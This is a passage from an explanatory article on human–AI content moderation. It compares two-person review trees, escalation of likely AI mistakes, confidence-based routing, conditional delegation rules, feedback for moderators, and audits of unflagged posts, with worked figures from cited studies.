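
h²(1 − a) > (1 − h)²a

Moderators who are right 80% of the time can improve any AI that is less than about 94% accurate. For moderators who are right 70% of the time, the limit is 84%, and for those who are right 60% of the time, it is 69%.

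The same formula works for recall, with each side's recall in place of its accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 posts, the moderator alone caught 12 of the 20 violations and the AI alone caught 16. The tree would catch about 15. It would make fewer mistakes overall than the AI because it would wrongly flag about 4 harmless posts instead of 9, but it would miss about one more violation.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

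These figures depend heavily on the mistakes being unrelated. Suppose instead that some posts fool all the moderators and the AI, perhaps because they use a new code word. The table varies the number of these posts while keeping the moderators at 80% accuracy and the AI at 85%. Mistakes on the remaining posts are unrelated.

| Posts that fool everybody | Accuracy of the tree | Human decisions per post |
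|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2% | 1.29 |
| 5% | 90.0% | 1.22 |
| 10% | 87.9% | 1.14 |
| 15% | 84.7% | 1.05 |

In the last row, people also make every mistake the AI makes, and the tree does slightly worse than the AI alone. It also uses the fewest second opinions there, because people and the AI agree when they make the same mistake, so nobody asks for another review. A platform that took a drop in disputes as a sign of quality could be badly misled.

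### Fake reviews and deepfakes

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on recorded judgements from ten earlier experiments, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. For each case, they applied the tree to the AI's answer and the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged the case unaided, and worked out how often the tree would have been right. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had seen the AI's advice.

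The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). In the beer-review dataset, however, the lead was only a fraction of a point. These are the results for the three tasks closest to moderation:

| Task | AI alone | Tree's lead over people with advice | 95% interval | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 points | 3.0 to 10.3 | 49% |
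| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 points | 1.1 to 7.8 | 42% |
| True and false headlines | 52% | 3.0 points | −4.2 to 9.9 | 48% |

The hotel reviews come from Lai and Tan's experiment, in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time. By the formula above, the tree would be right about 70% of the time, well ahead of people with advice but still far behind the AI. In another version of the experiment, participants saw the AI's verdict and its accuracy, and they beat the tree by 6 points. When people can barely do better than guessing, getting them to follow the AI helps more than keeping their judgments independent of it.

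The tree did better elsewhere because it made more use of the AI's correct answers, which is a little surprising given how much attention overreliance gets. When people disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time, while the second person in the tree sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. The second person backed the first person's correct answer only 47% of the time, while people with advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time. For every 100 cases, the tree made about 8 more right decisions where the AI was right and about 4 fewer where it was wrong.

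The tree therefore corrects fewer of the AI's mistakes than advice did in these experiments, but it does better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The gap between 71% and 47% also shows that people and the AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second person would be right equally often in both situations.

The tree also had higher recall than people with advice in all ten datasets, which is encouraging for a platform worried about missed violations. But it had fewer false positives in only half of them.

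How well the tree works depends heavily on the second person's accuracy. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the tree did 6 to 17 points better than advice when the second person came from the most accurate third of participants, with the size of the lead depending on the first person's skill. It did 1 to 3 points worse than advice when the second person came from the least accurate third. A platform could let newer moderators judge first and save its best ones for disputes.

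Even so, a person has to judge every post, so the tree won't work for a platform's whole stream. It could still work for appeals or a flagged queue. If the AI has flagged everything in the queue, the rule means that two people must agree to clear a post. The moderators described earlier reviewed 90 correct flags and 198 wrong ones. They upheld 90% of the correct flags and overturned 80% of the wrong ones. If two of them had to agree before clearing a post, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would remove 89 violations instead of 81. They would also wrongly remove about 71 harmless posts instead of 40, and 167 of the 288 posts would need a second review.

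Nobody in these ten experiments worked in such a tree. In a live system, a second moderator might realise that they only see disputed posts and start judging differently. The platform could hide this by mixing in posts that the first moderator and the AI agreed on, though that would add work.

### Escalating the posts the AI will get wrong

Escalation needs far fewer human decisions, provided the platform can tell which of the AI's decisions are likely to be wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, much simpler model to identify them. Most of the team works at Zefr, the brand-safety company whose comparison of moderators and AI was discussed earlier.

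A language model first classifies whether a post belongs to a category such as hate or violence, and outputs a single number meaning yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The researchers record the probability the model assigned to each answer, the confidence it reported, and whether it chose one of the inconclusive options. They then train a simpler model on posts with known answers to predict mistakes from these signals. For each new post, the simpler model estimates the chance that the language model is right, and the system escalates the post if that chance is below a threshold.

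Moderation teams can also use the inconclusive options to decide where to send a post. If a video's transcript is missing, a senior reviewer may be able to find the context. If the rule doesn't cover the case, the people who write the rules need to see the post, since another reviewer won't help much. Asking the language model to reason step by step before answering made it more confident without making its confidence more reliable, so the researchers left those results out.

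They tested the method on an OpenAI collection of 1,680 English texts and on the 1,500 videos from Zefr's earlier comparison. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, made 900 decisions about texts, 150 of them wrong, and the table shows how the method did on these decisions. The counts of escalated mistakes are derived from the published accuracy scores.

| Policy | Decisions escalated | AI mistakes among them | Published cost | Missed mistakes plus cost of reviews |
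|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the AI | 0 | 0 | \$127 | 150 |
| Escalate when the top two answers are close | 331 | 117 | \$132 | 245 |
| Escalate when the trained predictor expects a mistake | 148 | 105 | \$38 | 140 |

The predictor found 70% of the errors by escalating 16% of the decisions. Escalating the same share at random would have found 16% of the errors. The simple rule caught a few more errors but needed more than twice as many reviews.

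The fall in cost from \$127 to \$38 is harder to accept. The published formula counts the benefit of each caught mistake twice, first by leaving out the mistake's cost and then by subtracting that cost from the total. The last column shows the costs with this benefit counted once. Its unit is the cost of one missed mistake, and each review costs 0.64 units, as the researchers assumed. Counted this way, the predictor is only 7% cheaper than always trusting the AI.

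The reduction is small because a review weighted this heavily is worthwhile only when the AI is more than 64% likely to be wrong, and the share of escalated decisions that were wrong, 71%, was not far above that. If a missed mistake counted ten times as much as a review, which seems reasonable for credible threats, the predictor would cut the total by 60%.

Results on the videos were more mixed. Under the published formula, the predictor cost less than every simpler escalation rule for six of the nine language models. For two of the nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-32B, it cost more than letting the model decide everything.

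The cost calculation also assumes that reviewers judge every escalated post correctly. Nobody reviewed the escalated posts here, unlike in the small test on Korean comments described earlier. If reviewers got some of them wrong, both the accuracy and the saving would be lower.

### Why confidence may not find the mistakes

Shi and colleagues tested routing with real human answers on their AI-safety tasks and found no overall benefit. For each item, a router chose either a group of three raters or a language model, using signals such as the model's stated confidence and how often it gave the same answer when asked five times. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, signal, method of rescaling the signal, and pairing of model and raters, and reported the best of up to three routing rules for each.

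On average, these combinations were 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the raters and the model. This was despite choosing the best rule by its test results, which should, if anything, have made routing look better than it was. Perfect routing would have gained more than 10 points in the main comparison, between unassisted raters and the models. Some combinations improved accuracy, but generally by much less.

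Calibrating a model's confidence scores isn't enough to identify which posts to escalate. A model that is right about 65% of posts and assigns 65% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give a platform no basis for escalating one post over another. Rescaling can turn an overconfident 95% into a more accurate 70%, but if it lowers all the scores in the same way, their order doesn't change, and the platform would still escalate the same posts first.

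A router needs confidence scores that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. Claude Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's scored 0.68. Bachar and colleagues' predictor scored 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini on texts, which helps explain why it found so many of the mistakes. But it had trained on other examples from the same collection, so it may do worse on a platform where users keep inventing new ways to break the rules.

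A model that is well calibrated on average can still be poorly calibrated on particular kinds of content. In Shi and colleagues' data, rescaling improved overall calibration, but within individual datasets, confidence still differed from accuracy by 14 to 18 points on average. On a platform, a model that reports 80% confidence might be right 95% of the time on nudity and 65% of the time on sarcasm. A single confidence threshold would then escalate too many nude images and too few sarcastic insults.

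Finding the AI's mistakes also helps only if people do better on those items. Unassisted raters were right on about 37% of the items Sonnet got wrong and 76% of those it got right. If a router sent them 100 items, half of them Sonnet's mistakes, they would correct about 18 mistakes and introduce about 12. If only a third were mistakes, they would correct about 12 and introduce about 16, so keeping Sonnet's decisions would be better.

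At the same rates, reviewing the 148 decisions that GPT-4o-mini's predictor escalated would reduce the model's errors from 150 to about 122, while perfect reviewers would reduce them to 45. Trained moderators working with familiar rules should do better than raters on such difficult material. In fact-checking, Jain and colleagues gained 1.6 points by routing sentences according to the AI's confidence, partly because their raters were better than the AI on the sentences where it was unsure.

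A platform also has to decide whether moderators should see the AI's verdict on escalated posts. Shi and colleagues routed items between Gemini and raters who had used Gemini's smaller questions. Those raters were more confident, and the router chose their answers more often. The combination was half a point less accurate than one with unassisted raters, a difference that could be due to chance. On the items Sonnet got wrong, raters who saw its candidate answers were still 7 points less accurate after routing. These results give a platform some reason to hide the verdict, at least until the moderator has decided.

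### Writing the rules in advance

Under conditional delegation, people decide when the AI is reliable enough to act, whereas escalation leaves that decision to software. They do this before the system goes live. They search past posts for a word, look at how the AI classified the posts that contain it, and decide whether those classifications are good enough. If so, they write a rule that lets the system act on a new post only if it contains the word and the AI classifies it as toxic.

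*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* describes an earlier trial that shows why this approach might be useful. The researchers ran a version of their model on a Reddit community, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments.

The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers and analyzed data from 234. Half wrote rules for comments from Wikipedia, the site they had trained the model on. The others wrote rules for comments from Reddit, which the model had not been trained on. For each site, three groups saw the model's verdicts, and two of those also saw explanations. A fourth group had no model and wrote keyword rules that reported every comment containing a chosen word, much as Reddit's moderators do with Automoderator.

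| Comments | Delegation compared with the model alone | Delegation compared with plain keyword rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (familiar to the model) | Higher precision | Higher precision |
| Reddit (unfamiliar) | Higher precision | No better, and worse for one group |

On Wikipedia, people and the model together had higher precision than either the model alone or people's own keyword rules. This is a form of complementarity, but only in precision. The people had no special training, and each wrote roughly ten rules.

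On Wikipedia, even the word "you" could make a good rule for delegating comments to the model, because the model was good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. A keyword rule that reported every comment containing "you" would be useless because it couldn't make that distinction.

On Reddit, the model was too weak for this. Even when the researchers made it very strict, only 58% of the comments it labeled toxic were toxic. Reporting every comment that contained certain slurs worked better than using the model, because those slurs were such reliable signs of toxicity. The group that did worse than plain rules had seen a list of the words the model relied on most. One was a common swear word that often appears in harmless Reddit comments. In this group, 59% chose it as a rule, but it wasn't among the ten most popular choices of people who worked without the model.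 The list helped people write rules faster, but it seems to have led some of them to choose poor ones.

The study didn't report recall, on the assumption that volunteer moderators care more about avoiding false alarms. But the automatic part can't have higher recall than the model, because delegation can only act on posts that the model already judges toxic. Its recall will be lower than the model's whenever the rules leave out some posts that the model correctly judges toxic.

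Suppose a model catches 80 of 100 violations and the rules cover 50 of those 80. The overall recall then depends on what the platform does with everything else:

| Posts outside the rules | Violations caught (of 100) | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| The platform ignores them | 50 | Writing the rules |
| Moderators review those the model judged toxic and uphold 90% of its correct verdicts | 77 | The model's remaining flags |
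| Moderators review all of them and catch 70% of the violations | 85 | Most of the stream |

The researchers assumed the first option. Only the third option beats the model's recall of 80%, but it requires people to read almost everything. Delegation is therefore better suited to a platform that removes too many harmless posts than to one that misses too many violations. Someone also has to revisit the rules, since a word that signals abuse this year may be used as a joke or with pride next year.

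### Feedback on each decision

Many platforms will keep showing moderators the AI's output because it is convenient and can speed up decisions. Those moderators need a way to learn when to trust it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments never gave people the chance to learn this.

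They checked the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis to see whether participants found out the right answers as they worked. Participants did so in only ten papers. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback. As before, g compares the team with the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

| Experiments | Average g without feedback | Average g with feedback | Difference (95% interval) |
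|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

The researchers estimated the differences separately, so they don't exactly match the other columns. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the overall difference would be 3.4 points, enough to turn a small average loss into a small gain. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

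The result for explanations makes sense because false explanations can be persuasive. Someone who never learns the right answer may come to trust fluent explanations. With feedback, they might notice that the AI's explanations sound just as convincing when it is wrong about sarcasm, and start checking posts that might be sarcastic more carefully.

But the evidence is weak. None of the experiments randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Only 24 of the 370 comparisons combined feedback with explanations, and each of the averages with feedback could be zero. However, the direction of the result stayed the same when the researchers accounted for other features of the experiments one at a time. None of the ten papers with feedback was about moderation. Their tasks included screening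 baggage X-rays, sorting recyclables and answering law school admission questions.

Nearly all the feedback in those experiments came straight after each decision. Moderators rarely get feedback so quickly, and they may get none when they and the AI both miss a violation.

### Hidden test posts and random audits

A platform can give moderators the feedback they lack by mixing test posts into the queue. Several experienced reviewers first agree on the right verdict for each test post without seeing any AI output. The platform then shows the post to moderators like any other, with the AI's real verdict beside it, and afterwards tells them whether they were right. None of the moderation experiments described earlier tested this, so the argument for it rests on reasoning and on results from other tasks.

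The most useful test posts are ones the AI gets wrong. Harmless posts that the AI flagged show whether moderators simply accept flags, and violations that it cleared show whether moderators still check unflagged posts. Adding violations that the AI caught lets the platform estimate both numbers in the break-even formula, which are the share of correct flags that moderators uphold and the share of missed violations that they catch. The platform needs a fair number of these test posts. If moderators catch 30% of the violations the AI missed, 50 independent judgements of such posts would measure that rate to within about 13 percentage points, and 200 to within about 6.

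Test posts also make violations less rare. In the hate-speech example, only one unflagged tweet in 668 was hateful. Adding 20 hateful test posts to every 1,000 unflagged tweets would raise that to about one in 47 and add 2% to the work. If moderators miss rare violations partly because they have stopped expecting any, the test posts might help. But violations would still make up only about 2% of what moderators see, less than the 4% at which drivers missed so many hazards.

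Moderators may learn to recognise the test posts, especially if the platform reuses them or picks old controversies. If the test posts come from user reports, they will represent only the AI misses that somebody noticed, and moderators could score well on them while still overlooking the kinds of violation that nobody reports.

A platform can look for missed violations by auditing a random sample of unflagged posts, which people judge without seeing the AI's verdict. Because neither users' reports nor the AI's confidence affects which posts are picked, the share of violations in the sample estimates the share among all unflagged posts.

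Audits take many hours when violations are rare. In the example of 100,000 tweets, flagging alone had 50% recall. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged tweets would contain about 15 hateful ones and take about 100 hours to read at the earlier rate of 100 an hour. If an audit found exactly 15, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 64%, from chance alone. Auditors could usually narrow this range with the same amount of work by sampling more heavily from posts just below the flagging cut-off and correcting for that when they estimate recall.

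Auditors' mistakes matter even more. If auditors wrongly judged 1% of the harmless tweets to be hateful, they would report about 100 false violations alongside the 15 real ones, and the AI would appear to miss far more than it does. At least one other person should therefore check every violation an audit finds, without knowing the first auditor's verdict. If the second person made mistakes at the same rate, independently of the first, only about one false violation would remain after the second check.

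The platform can also have people who haven't seen the AI's answer audit posts where a moderator upheld the AI's flag, since the AI and the moderator may have made the same mistake. The auditors' labels are also useful as training data because, unlike ordinary moderation decisions, they are made without seeing the AI's answer and so are less likely to pass the current model's mistakes on to the next one.
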